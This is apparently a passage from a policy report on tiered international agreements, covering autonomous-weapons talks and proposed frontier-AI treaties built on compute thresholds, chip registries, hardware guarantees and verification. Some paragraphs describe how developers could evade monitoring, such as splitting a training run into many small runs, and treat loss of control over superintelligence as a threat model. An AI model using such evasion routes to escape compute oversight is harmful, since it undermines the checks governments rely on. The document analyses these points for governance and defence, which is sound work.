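Supporters could instead negotiate outside the CCW and adopt a treaty by vote. They could hold their own conferences for governments that endorse the aim, as with mines and cluster munitions. Or, as with the nuclear ban, they could negotiate through the General Assembly, where opponents could take part but would have no veto.

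The strongest reason to negotiate a separate treaty is that consensus talks keep weakening the text without bringing its opponents any closer to a binding commitment. Austria's complaint about deleted paragraphs fits that account, as does Russia's request in September that the expert group remain a forum for discussion. A government that wanted to deflect pressure for strict rules, as British officials did in the 1970s, could welcome a mandate to keep elaborating the text. There are no archives yet to show whether any government intends this.

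A separate treaty could also go further than the experts' elements by prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people, a prohibition that the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots both regard as essential. Members could adopt it among themselves and use it to put pressure on other states, as the mine ban put pressure on the United States for a time.

A protocol could also lead to a separate treaty. A weak protocol on autonomous weapons in 2028 might persuade more governments to negotiate outside the CCW, as the amended mines protocol did. The danger is that it instead satisfies governments that want some agreement but are not committed to a ban. Unlike the states that rejected the draft protocol on cluster munitions in 2011, supporters of rules on autonomous weapons have no treaty of their own to fall back on.

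### Why landmines may be a poor model

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer (2021) compare autonomous weapons with blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. They argue that the campaign against autonomous weapons has copied too much from earlier campaigns, and that a strategy that worked for those other weapons is unlikely to work here. They still want autonomous weapons regulated.

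The main difference is that a landmine is a distinct object, while autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon. A drone that attacks only on a pilot's command may look identical to one that selects its own targets, and a software update might turn the first into the second. Members of the mine ban could destroy their stocks and show others that they had done so, but an army has no comparable way to show that it has given up autonomous attacks.

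The victims of autonomous weapons are also harder to show to the public. Survivors and photographs of their injuries helped the campaigns against mines and cluster munitions. When an autonomous weapon may have killed someone, outsiders often cannot tell whether a person approved the strike. Anews notes that armies are now putting more autonomy into their systems, but public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in individual attacks.

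Military value matters too. Many governments that gave up antipersonnel mines thought they could defend themselves without them. But an army whose enemy jams its radio links has a strong reason to want drones that can finish an attack without a pilot, and it may expect to need them more over time.

These differences weaken the case for an Oslo-style ban more than the case for leaving the CCW. A separate treaty could require human control over attacks in general, so it would not need to distinguish one kind of drone from another. Its members would still have trouble proving that they complied. And a country that gives up autonomous weapons, unlike one that clears its minefields, gains little protection unless the armies that threaten it give them up too. The absence of the major powers would therefore probably weaken a treaty on autonomous weapons more than it weakened the mine ban.

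### Voluntary commitments on military AI

Governments have also made political promises about military AI, which show what each state will accept in public. These promises do not bind anyone, so they are not tiers of membership.

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. They agree to use military AI in line with international law, test it, train its users, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration does not prohibit any weapons. Austria has endorsed it, while China and Russia have not.

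A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in 2023, where the United States and China supported a general call to action. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed text and China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the declaration, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. The United States and China declined.

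Support for the voluntary texts shrank from one summit to the next, which suggests that such texts do not reliably lead states towards stricter commitments. The two countries with the largest investments in AI were among those that stopped endorsing them. The American reversal probably had more to do with a change of administration in Washington than with the wording, but it is a weakness of non-binding promises that a new government can simply drop them.

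### Four states' positions so far

| Instrument or proposal | United States | China | Russia | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCW and all its protocols | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Experts' elements of September 2026 (non-binding) | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | Joined consensus | Joined consensus |
| Political declaration of 2023 (non-binding) | Endorsed | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | Endorsed |
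| UN committee resolution of October 2026 | Against | Abstained | Against | For |
| Binding treaty on autonomous weapons | Opposes | Supports in principle, when conditions are ripe | Opposes | Supports |

None of the four has yet accepted a binding rule written for autonomous weapons, so there is no partial membership in the strict sense. If the experts produced a non-binding instrument in 2028 and other states adopted a separate treaty, Austria would probably accept both. The United States might accept only the non-binding instrument, though it refused the last summit text. Russia has endorsed the least, and may cooperate with the expert group only if the result remains non-binding.

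China's position is the hardest to classify. In 2021 Human Rights Watch listed it as a supporter of new law, but only of a ban on use, which would leave China free to develop and produce the weapons. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations describes this position as calculated ambiguity, according to Excélsior. A protocol that restricted use but not production would test whether China's stated support is sincere. It would also resemble the mines protocol, which China accepted while staying out of the treaty banning mines.

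## Designs for tiered agreements on advanced AI and compute

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years, but most detailed treaty designs for civilian AI come from researchers. These designs concern the training of frontier models, and none is in force. Some would let a state accept one set of duties and decline another, as states do with landmine agreements. Others would put every member under the same rules.

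### Counting compute

Most of the designs use the amount of compute in a training run to determine whether the run is regulated. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training. A large run also needs thousands of specialised chips from a few manufacturers, so it is hard to hide.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023, whose thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The table compares these with the thresholds in a European law and in an American executive order that Donald Trump revoked in 2025.

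| Proposal or rule | Oversight or reporting above | Only a joint international laboratory may train above | Nobody may train above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil | 10^21 | 10^24 | |
| Tolga Bilge | 10^23 | 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Robert Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | | |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10^25 | | |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | | |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | | |

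OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, according to figures in Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. All four proposals would have covered that training run, but the American order would not have. Bilge's proposal would have allowed only the joint laboratory to carry it out.

The columns classify training runs, not states, much as the two-tier approach classifies autonomous weapons. A government that joined Bilge's treaty would accept both the joint laboratory and the ban. Negotiators could create tiers of membership by putting oversight in one treaty and the ban in another, but a state that accepted only oversight could then train the models that parties to the ban had agreed not to train.

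Thresholds also need regular revision, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Miotti and Wasil propose that members meet at least once a year to review the threshold. Because a party can normally decline a treaty amendment, each revision could leave some members bound by the old threshold and others by the new one. To prevent this, a compute treaty has to specify in advance who may change the threshold.

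### A treaty that applies above a threshold

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty that would require oversight above a compute threshold. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and corporate governance. A network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits. The network could order a developer to pause if it found the risks unacceptable.

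One treaty covers both the audits and the power to pause, so there is a single tier of membership. Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore, the United States and the EU already had safety institutes or similar bodies when the proposal appeared, and could take part most easily. Members would mainly gain assurance that other members were not neglecting safety. Without an agreement, competition may push each state to do so, and a dangerous model trained in one country can do harm in others.

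The treaty would be stricter if developers had to prove their models safe than if a pause required proof of danger. Righetti points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may not be dangerous. It could answer questions about biology and still be no help to an amateur who wants to build a weapon. Righetti therefore wants tests that would convince policymakers of the danger, such as a controlled trial with non-experts. Miotti and Wasil would instead require the developer to show that its model is safe, so uncertain evidence would lead to a pause. Even with the same threshold, a country with large AI companies would give up much more by accepting this rule.

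### A framework convention with later protocols

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, instead proposes starting with a framework convention that nearly every state could join. Its members would accept general duties, such as reducing the risks of advanced AI and sharing its benefits. A regular conference of the parties would then negotiate protocols with more detailed rules, perhaps including one on model evaluation. In most framework conventions, only members of the parent treaty can join a protocol, so membership would normally be nested.

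They fear that countries will otherwise split between two rival AI treaties. The United States and its allies might agree on model safety, with duties light enough to preserve their lead. China might then bring the countries that felt excluded into a second treaty with more benefit-sharing and stricter limits on risk. A vague convention could keep both groups in the same negotiations.

Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that starting with a vague convention can delay specific duties. The Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the climate convention it belongs to, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after, though the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer followed its own convention by only four months. Some governments also treat a general duty as the most they have to do. Villalobos and Maas therefore want a "hybrid" convention, which would contain specific, binding duties from the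 start wherever states already agree and leave only the disputed subjects to protocols.

Their examples of what governments could agree on are optimistic. They suggest prohibiting highly advanced systems that can plan far ahead, that might pursue goals their developers did not intend, or that people could easily misuse. As evidence of common ground, they cite UN resolutions in favour of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and a growing view that some kinds of AI should be prohibited. But a government can vote for such a resolution and still oppose a ban on systems that plan far ahead, which its own companies may be trying to build.

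The hybrid would require more of a new member than the CCW does, because the parent treaty would itself impose substantial duties. The parent treaty could also list protocols that members must negotiate, with deadlines. This would speed up agreement only if governments negotiated seriously, and a state could attend every session and then decline to join the resulting protocol. Non-nuclear members of the NPT have waited more than fifty years on a similar promise to negotiate.

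Members would take part in all later negotiations. The convention could also make access to other members' markets or to some benefits of AI depend on compliance. Villalobos and Maas want an international institution to verify compliance immediately. If governments refuse, the convention could start with basic checks, which the conference of the parties could develop further without a new protocol. This would avoid the IAEA's problem of having stronger inspection rights only in states that volunteered for them.

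A framework convention can still lose coherence if states ratify different protocols with different reservations, as the paper notes. Requiring states to join a minimum number of protocols would not prevent this by itself, because they can choose different combinations, as Cuba and South Korea did under the CCW.

### An agency, a chip agreement and an allied partnership

Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, relies more on incentives. He describes four institutions that could grow out of existing policy over years or decades. The first is domestic regulation, under which companies would notify their government before a frontier training run, protect the model from theft, report on their data centres and share the results of safety tests. The other three are international.

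| Institution | Likely members | Main duty | Main gain | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA | US allies, probably without China | Apply common standards to frontier training | Help with research and access to AI | Comparison of published documents, then remote monitoring, later visits to data centres |
| Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT | Chip producers and compliant importers | Track advanced chips and refuse large exports to non-compliant states | A continuing supply of chips | Chip registry, audits and location checks |
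| Allied partnership | The United States, its allies and companies | Carry out frontier training together | A part in projects that few could afford alone | Training at facilities with extensive security controls |

The chip agreement would give states a reason to accept the agency's standards. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states found compliant, much as the NPT restricts nuclear exports to states without safeguards. A country could not easily avoid the rule by stockpiling chips, because newer generations would soon make them uncompetitive. India, by contrast, lost no essential supply by staying out of the mine ban.

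Few states would have to agree at the start, because the companies that control the main steps in making these chips are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps depend on one to three firms. Belfield compares this with the goods that nuclear exporters control, each of which has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The restriction would also be narrow, since Belfield estimates that it would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips.

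To find smuggled chips, officials would give each one a unique identity and record every transfer. They could also check a chip's location by sending it an encrypted challenge and timing the reply. A chip that should be in Europe but has gone to China would take longer to reply, and its owner cannot make the signal travel faster.

The agency and the chip agreement are nested tiers, because a state has to satisfy the agency before it can buy chips freely. A state cannot join the allied partnership just by accepting more duties, however, because the project is for American allies. Belfield would start the partnership with a pilot, gradually bring in the remaining frontier projects, and finally seek agreements with adversaries.

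China's absence is the largest gap. Belfield thinks general hostility, Chinese objections to American chip controls and Western fears of espionage make an agency without China more likely. He still argues that the chip agreement would be an improvement for China, because it would offer a route to advanced chips in return for verified assurances. He also concedes that states might see the agreement as another unfair division like the NPT's. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many chips, could resent having to pass the producers' test.

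### One strict regime led by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop frontier AI development instead of supervising it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. An agreement that left some countries free to continue would defeat their purpose. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else did.

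Their draft treaty has fifteen articles and sets these limits on training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The state submits the code and data in advance; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve; only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

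The upper limit is a hundredth of the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order. It is also below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024. The treaty's technical body could allow exceptions, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars.

To enforce the limits, members would move every large group of AI chips into declared and monitored facilities within 120 days. "Large" means more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. This number follows from the training limits. At half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so reaching the lower threshold takes:

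*10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) = 625,000 seconds, or about a week*

Reaching 10^24 takes a hundred times as long, about two years. Someone with unmonitored chips could therefore cross the lower threshold, but reaching the prohibited level would be impractical.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need about 1.2 × 10^22 in four years, barely enough to require approval. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI and on more efficient AI chips. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers to check compliance. The treaty is therefore far stricter than Belfield's institutions, which limit how companies train frontier models but do not restrict research.

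#### Two governments with a veto

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and the council's only initial members would be the United States and China. Both would have to agree to any council decision, and either could veto the technical body's actions. Other parties could join the council's discussions only if the council selected them.

Every member has the same training limits, so the agreement has a single tier, but it has two classes of member. Unlike the nuclear powers in the NPT, the states on the council give up the same technology as everyone else, but they control the rules. Amendments take effect for all parties as soon as the council's members agree, so an ordinary member could not keep the original text the way some CCW parties did with the mines protocol. This solves the problem of revising thresholds, but most of the world would have to accept future duties in advance.

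The veto also covers surprise inspections, which need the council's consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. The draft partly compensates for the veto by having each of the two governments run its own verification effort, supported by its intelligence agencies.

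#### Members and non-members

Members could keep their AI chips and continue running existing models under supervision. Non-members would normally be refused AI chips and the equipment to make them, and would need case-by-case authorisation for other advanced chips. They could still rent monitored computing power inside member countries, although Scher and colleagues also mention banning this.

The draft would let a member take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that any state, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence. These could include sabotaging the project by cyberattack, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. Members would try sanctions and diplomacy first unless time was short. The parties would agree not to treat such an attack as aggression.

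A state that never joined has made no such promise. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter to justify force against it, arguing that superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone. Many lawyers would reject that argument because it allows force long before an armed attack is imminent. None of the arms treaties discussed so far authorises an attack on a country that stays out.

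Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but its disputed status would make it harder to join a treaty led by China. Under one proposal, Taiwan would instead declare itself bound by the treaty and accept inspections, as it has done with the NPT.

#### Where tiers could still appear

The paper says that in practice, separate agreements would probably cover different parts of its draft, as happened with nuclear weapons. If so, a government might accept chip tracking and refuse the research limits. Negotiators who wanted to prevent this would have to make each agreement a condition of the others.

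The draft also comes with a possible path to the full agreement in stages. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration and share information about AI, then exchange confidential annual reports and give notice of large training runs. Limits and verification would follow. Other countries could copy the reporting rules early on. These successive stages would become tiers if a country could stay permanently at the reporting stage while others accepted the limits. Refusing chips to non-members is meant to make that unattractive.

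### Layers of enforcement

Hardware-based designs differ in who operates each mechanism. A government can keep a domestic register of chips and require data centres to report how they use them. Two rivals can add bilateral controls. For example, Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's large chip clusters. For multilateral control, manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their approval.

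Domestic, bilateral and multilateral mechanisms of this kind are layers of enforcement, and a single treaty could require its members to accept all of them. They become tiers of membership only if states can accept some without the others, for instance the register but not the multilateral approvals.

Such a refusal is harder to sustain against a lock built into a chip than against a written rule, because the lock stays there after export. A country that declined the multilateral agreement but bought the chips would still depend on the approving governments without having a vote among them, so the supplier would in effect have decided the country's position.

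### Groups that a supplier assigns

In January 2025, the United States tried to sort all countries into three groups through a Commerce Department rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion.

| Group | Examples | Terms for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 close partners | Finland, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Few restrictions |
| Most other countries | Austria, Estonia, India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia | A national cap, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies |
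| Countries under US arms embargoes, and Macau | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia | Almost no exports |

Each country in the middle group was capped at 790 million units of processing performance until the end of 2027. An H100 counts for 15,824 units, so each country could import roughly 50,000 of them, fewer than one large data centre can hold.

The groups did not follow existing alliances. Finland was in the top group, while its NATO allies Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland were in the middle. A government in the middle group could double its cap by negotiating and signing an arrangement with the United States on export controls and technology security, but signing did not guarantee a place in the top group.

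Companies were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Older controls on exports to China remained, but in December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips, which the government had previously kept from China, to approved customers there. Belfield had expected strong bipartisan support for keeping the controls in place for the foreseeable future.

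The table compares this rule with the three designs that would also use access to chips, markets or AI as an incentive.

| Arrangement | Who decides a state's position | How a state can improve it | Who can change the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention (Villalobos and Maas) | The state, protocol by protocol | Join another protocol | The parties |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | The state applies; others judge whether it complies | Meet the agency's standards | The members |
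| Superintelligence agreement (Scher and colleagues) | The state decides whether to join; the council decides who governs | Join, then seek a council seat | The council |
| US chip rule of 2025 | The United States | Negotiate with Washington | The United States |

Assigned groups are much quicker to create than chosen tiers, which states must negotiate. The United States didn't need a conference, ratifications or the consent of countries such as Poland. Because countries don't have to consent, a country's group is a poor guide to what it has agreed to do. Germany was in the top group but had not promised to limit its own frontier training, and it would not have broken any treaty by training a dangerous model. A state that joins a chosen tier owes duties to the other members, who can hold it to them.

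Belfield's chip agreement lies between the two. Suppliers would still withhold chips, but they would apply a published standard that any state could try to meet. Its fairness would depend on whether the agency judged friends and rivals alike. If an American ally could fail and a Chinese partner could pass, states would be choosing their own tier by deciding whether to meet the standard.

### What exists in late 2026

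Existing agreements between governments on civilian AI are much weaker than any of these designs.

| Instrument | Participants | Subject | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | Open to the council's members, the EU and states that helped to negotiate it; others need the parties' unanimous consent | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes, for states that ratify, once enough have done so |
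| Summit declarations at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, 2023 to 2025 | Different groups of governments each time | Safety, cooperation and access to AI | No |
| UN General Assembly resolutions, 2024 | All UN members | Trustworthy AI and help for poorer countries | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed by China in 2025 | Open to interested countries | Cooperation and shared access to AI | The proposal creates no duties |
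| US-China dialogue, announced in September 2026 | United States and China | AI incidents and advanced AI | No limits on AI announced |

The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty in the table, and it sets no compute threshold. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from the council's own members. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the day it opened for signature. Villalobos and Maas criticise the text because it largely repeats duties that states already have and makes exceptions for national security, defence and work done before a system is deployed.

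The convention gives its parties a small choice that can create tiers. Its rules apply to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, each party declares whether it will apply the convention's obligations or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". Two full members can therefore have quite different duties regarding the companies that build frontier models.

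The summit declarations have not developed into anything stricter. The United States and China both endorsed the first one, at Bletchley in Britain. At Seoul in 2024, governments said they would work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds for severe risk, hoping to have proposals by the next summit. The declaration from that summit, in Paris in February 2025, contained no such thresholds. China signed it, but the United States and Britain refused.

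According to Axios, the United States announced after a presidential summit in September 2026 that it and China would open a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China's statement calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The plan resembles the early stages that Scher and colleagues describe, in which the two powers set up secure communications before they limit anything. It does not yet include the confidential reports or the advance notice of large training runs that would come next in their sequence.

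Some jurisdictions have binding rules on frontier training. The EU AI Act places duties on companies that offer models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in the European market, wherever those companies are based. But the Act is not a treaty that other governments can join, and it does not oblige them to regulate their own developers.

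## Whether tiered membership could limit the risks of advanced AI

Governments could build tiers out of the AI designs proposed so far. A weak tier with many members might require reporting and basic safety tests, while a strict tier with fewer members limited training itself. The argument that this would make advanced AI safer has five premises:

1. Only a few states can build frontier AI, so an agreement needs only a few crucial members.
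2. A broad weak tier stops companies from moving dangerous work to countries outside the strict tier.
3. Parties can check whether others comply.
4. Parties can tighten the rules as fast as the technology improves.
5. A state does not put itself at a disadvantage by joining the strict tier.

The premises depend on one another. If the rules lag behind the technology, for example, more and more states will be able to build dangerous systems without breaking the rules.

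### How many states can build frontier AI

The United States builds the most capable models, and China is its only close rival. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. Chipmaking is also concentrated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) names only three companies that could make the most advanced processors in 2023: TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States.

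However, the number of capable states could grow. Ansari found that experts disagree about China's chip industry. One considers it generations behind in key equipment, while another thinks some Chinese chips are close to recent Western designs. Developers also no longer need to put all their chips in one place. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) across several continents over ordinary internet connections. In one project, the machines synchronised only every 38 minutes, which would make it hard for outsiders to recognise the activity as AI training.

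Models of that size are far below the frontier, and nobody knows whether this kind of training can keep up with it. So the premise holds for the best models at any given time, but it is weaker for a fixed level of capability. If only two countries can build a model this year, many others may be able to build it a few years later. An agreement to stop dangerous capabilities from appearing anywhere would therefore need more members over time.

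### When the least restrained state determines the risk

In the earlier example of ten states, each willing to accept between 1 and 10 units of restraint, two tiers did better than a single treaty because every state's restraint counted towards the total. Some AI risks don't depend on the total. If superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, as Scher and colleagues argue, safety depends on the least restrained state able to build it.

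Suppose that only states 4 and 9 are capable. Then:

*safety = the lower of state 4's restraint and state 9's restraint*

| Arrangement | State 4 | State 9 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| One treaty at 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tiers at 3 and 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| One treaty at 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tiers at 4 and 7 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| One treaty at 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

With tiers at 3 and 7, state 9 accepts more than twice as much restraint as it would under a single treaty at 3, but safety doesn't improve. Negotiators would do better to raise the weak tier from 3 to 4. If they raised it to 5, state 4 would stay out and safety would fall to zero. Negotiators therefore need to know how much restraint the most reluctant capable state will accept, and that state has an incentive to understate it.

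The strict tier helps only if it changes what other states do. Its members might offer state 4 chips or access to advanced models in return for accepting 7 units, which would raise safety to 7. They might instead withhold chips until state 4 can no longer build frontier AI. Safety would then depend on state 9 alone and again reach 7. But the strict tier could make matters worse. State 4 may leave the weak tier if it sees a chance to overtake a restrained rival, and safety would then fall to zero. Safety also falls to zero if better algorithms make state 2 capable of building frontier AI, because state 2 joined neither tier.

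Few real risks depend on the worst state alone. Suppose states 4 and 9 each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

*1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19 percent*

If the strict tier cuts state 9's chance to 1 percent, the combined chance falls to 10.9 percent. That is a large improvement, but the total cannot fall below state 4's 10 percent, whatever state 9 does.

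The least restrained state matters most for some risks, and the clearest example is loss of control over a superintelligent system. Another is the release of an open-weight model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, because anyone can download and run the model, and nobody can recall it once it is public.

The additive example fits harms made up of many separate incidents, such as fraud, routine cyberattacks and failures of deployed systems. Finke cites a database that lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. If half the world's governments made their companies prevent such incidents, the number would probably fall whatever the other half did. Competitive pressure to neglect safety fits neither case well, because one state's restraint might reassure its rivals or tempt them to pull ahead.

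### Keeping work from moving abroad

A developer can try to avoid strict rules by renting computing power in another country or dividing a training run among several providers. BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. According to an analysis that Ansari cites, a developer could in theory disguise a run of that size as 58 runs of 10^22 FLOP. Each would be too small to need approval under the limits that Scher and colleagues propose.

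A broad weak tier could make this harder by requiring cloud companies in every member state to identify their customers and share records of large runs. Governments already do something similar for banks through the Financial Action Task Force, whose members adopt common rules against money laundering and review one another's compliance. They coordinate without a formal treaty, so a weak tier might not need one either.

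But a company that moved from state 9 to state 4 would still only have to meet the weak tier's rules. The weak tier would make the move visible but wouldn't prevent it. Cloud records also don't cover companies that train models in their own data centres, so governments would need a chip registry too.

Members of the strict tier could respond by refusing chips or market access to companies that exceed the strict limit anywhere. This might work while they control the chip supply, but it would in effect impose the strict limit on countries that accepted only the weak one. Practical experience is limited. The 2023 American executive order set reporting duties for cloud providers, but the government revoked it before anyone tested those duties against a customer determined to evade them.

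### What inspectors can check now

Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware by how close they are to use. The table gives examples.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, electricity monitoring, inspections of data centres, export controls |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer identity checks, a chip registry, software that checks a chip's location |
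| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant operation counters on chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that cannot start until several governments approve them cryptographically |

These ratings are one author's reading of published work, and secret research may be further along.

Even the usable tools have gaps. Software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but the cloud users in those tests weren't trying to hide anything. Electricity monitoring can reveal a large computing centre without showing whether it is training a model or simulating the climate. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their own operations, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, not to withstand tampering.

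Secure on-chip controls, the tools that a strict treaty needs most, will take the longest to put in place. Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that the new chips would need another four years to spread widely. If work began in 2026, the chips would therefore be in wide use between about 2032 and 2034. By then other countries may be making advanced chips, and today's producers would no longer be able to insist on the controls. Ansari puts this at around 2032 in the pessimistic scenario and around 2036 in the optimistic one.

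This timetable is a reason to start with a weak tier, because governments can already run reporting and licensing systems at home. A strict tier is still possible, since inspectors can visit data centres today. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuing physical access to chips until better hardware exists. The main obstacle to that plan for now is political, because the United States and China would have to admit each other's inspectors to buildings that hold commercial and military secrets.

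### What flexible hardware guarantees would add

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make such checks less intrusive. Manufacturers would seal each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor could certify that a developer trained a model with less than an agreed amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure or the model's design. Tampering with the enclosure would erase the secret keys that make the processor's certificates credible.

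Governments could change the rules through software updates, perhaps every three months, and a chip that missed one would stop working. In principle, identical chips could therefore serve both tiers. They would certify reports in every member state, and only in strict-tier states would they also block training runs above the limit. A state could move to the strict tier without replacing its hardware.

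Petrie and colleagues think some version is feasible, but that strong physical security could take several years to achieve. The processor also cannot determine how people will use a result. For example, someone who has a model search a program for security flaws may want to repair them or exploit them.

The factories would need watching too. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest taking about one finished device in a thousand for extensive testing. If a manufacturer slipped in 1,000 sabotaged devices, the chance that testers would pick at least one is:

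*1 − 0.999^1000 = about 63 percent*

If 100 devices were sabotaged, random testing would have under a 10 percent chance of detecting the sabotage, and a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model. Random testing would therefore have to supplement guards, cameras and seals in the factories.

### How fast a compute threshold erodes

As algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold covers less and less. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then:

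*compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ g^t*

The table applies this to a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Years from now | If efficiency triples each year | If it improves sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After three years, a treaty that still regulated only runs above 10^26 FLOP would miss this capability by a factor of 27 or 216.

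The threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The study's 95 percent range is about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, so a sixfold rate would be slightly above it. The data end in 2023, and the rate may have changed since. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, as much as roughly two years of ordinary progress.

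The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to shrink. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 16 H100s. To give the same assurance at the threefold rate, that limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three years. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

Treaty amendments are too slow to keep the threshold up to date. The amended mines protocol took effect 31 months after its adoption. In that time, efficiency would improve about 17-fold at the slower rate and a hundredfold at the faster one. Negotiators could instead have the treaty lower the threshold automatically each year, but they would have to guess the rate. If they assumed a threefold yearly improvement and the true rate was sixfold, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years.

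Some governments will want to raise the threshold instead. Ansari reports that the compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months, and cites a recommendation that the EU raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Raising it makes sense if the aim is to regulate only the largest developers, but a threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger has to fall. Treaty partners would need to agree on the threshold's purpose before agreeing on a formula for adjusting it.

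Developers can also build on existing models. Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute, so someone could adapt a 10^26 FLOP model with less than 10^24 FLOP. A company could also train a large model, never release it, and use it to help train a smaller one that stays below the compute threshold.

Open-weight models make both problems harder to contain. Many of the strongest ones are Chinese, so the seven-month gap between Chinese and American models roughly indicates how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. Unless the weak tier also restricts open-weight releases, a capability that only a few companies have today could be available for anyone to download within a year.

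### Whether members of the strict tier lose by joining

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival states to ask when it pays to break an AI agreement. If both states comply, each gets a value of 1. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. The state that breaks the agreement first can expect:

*value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning*

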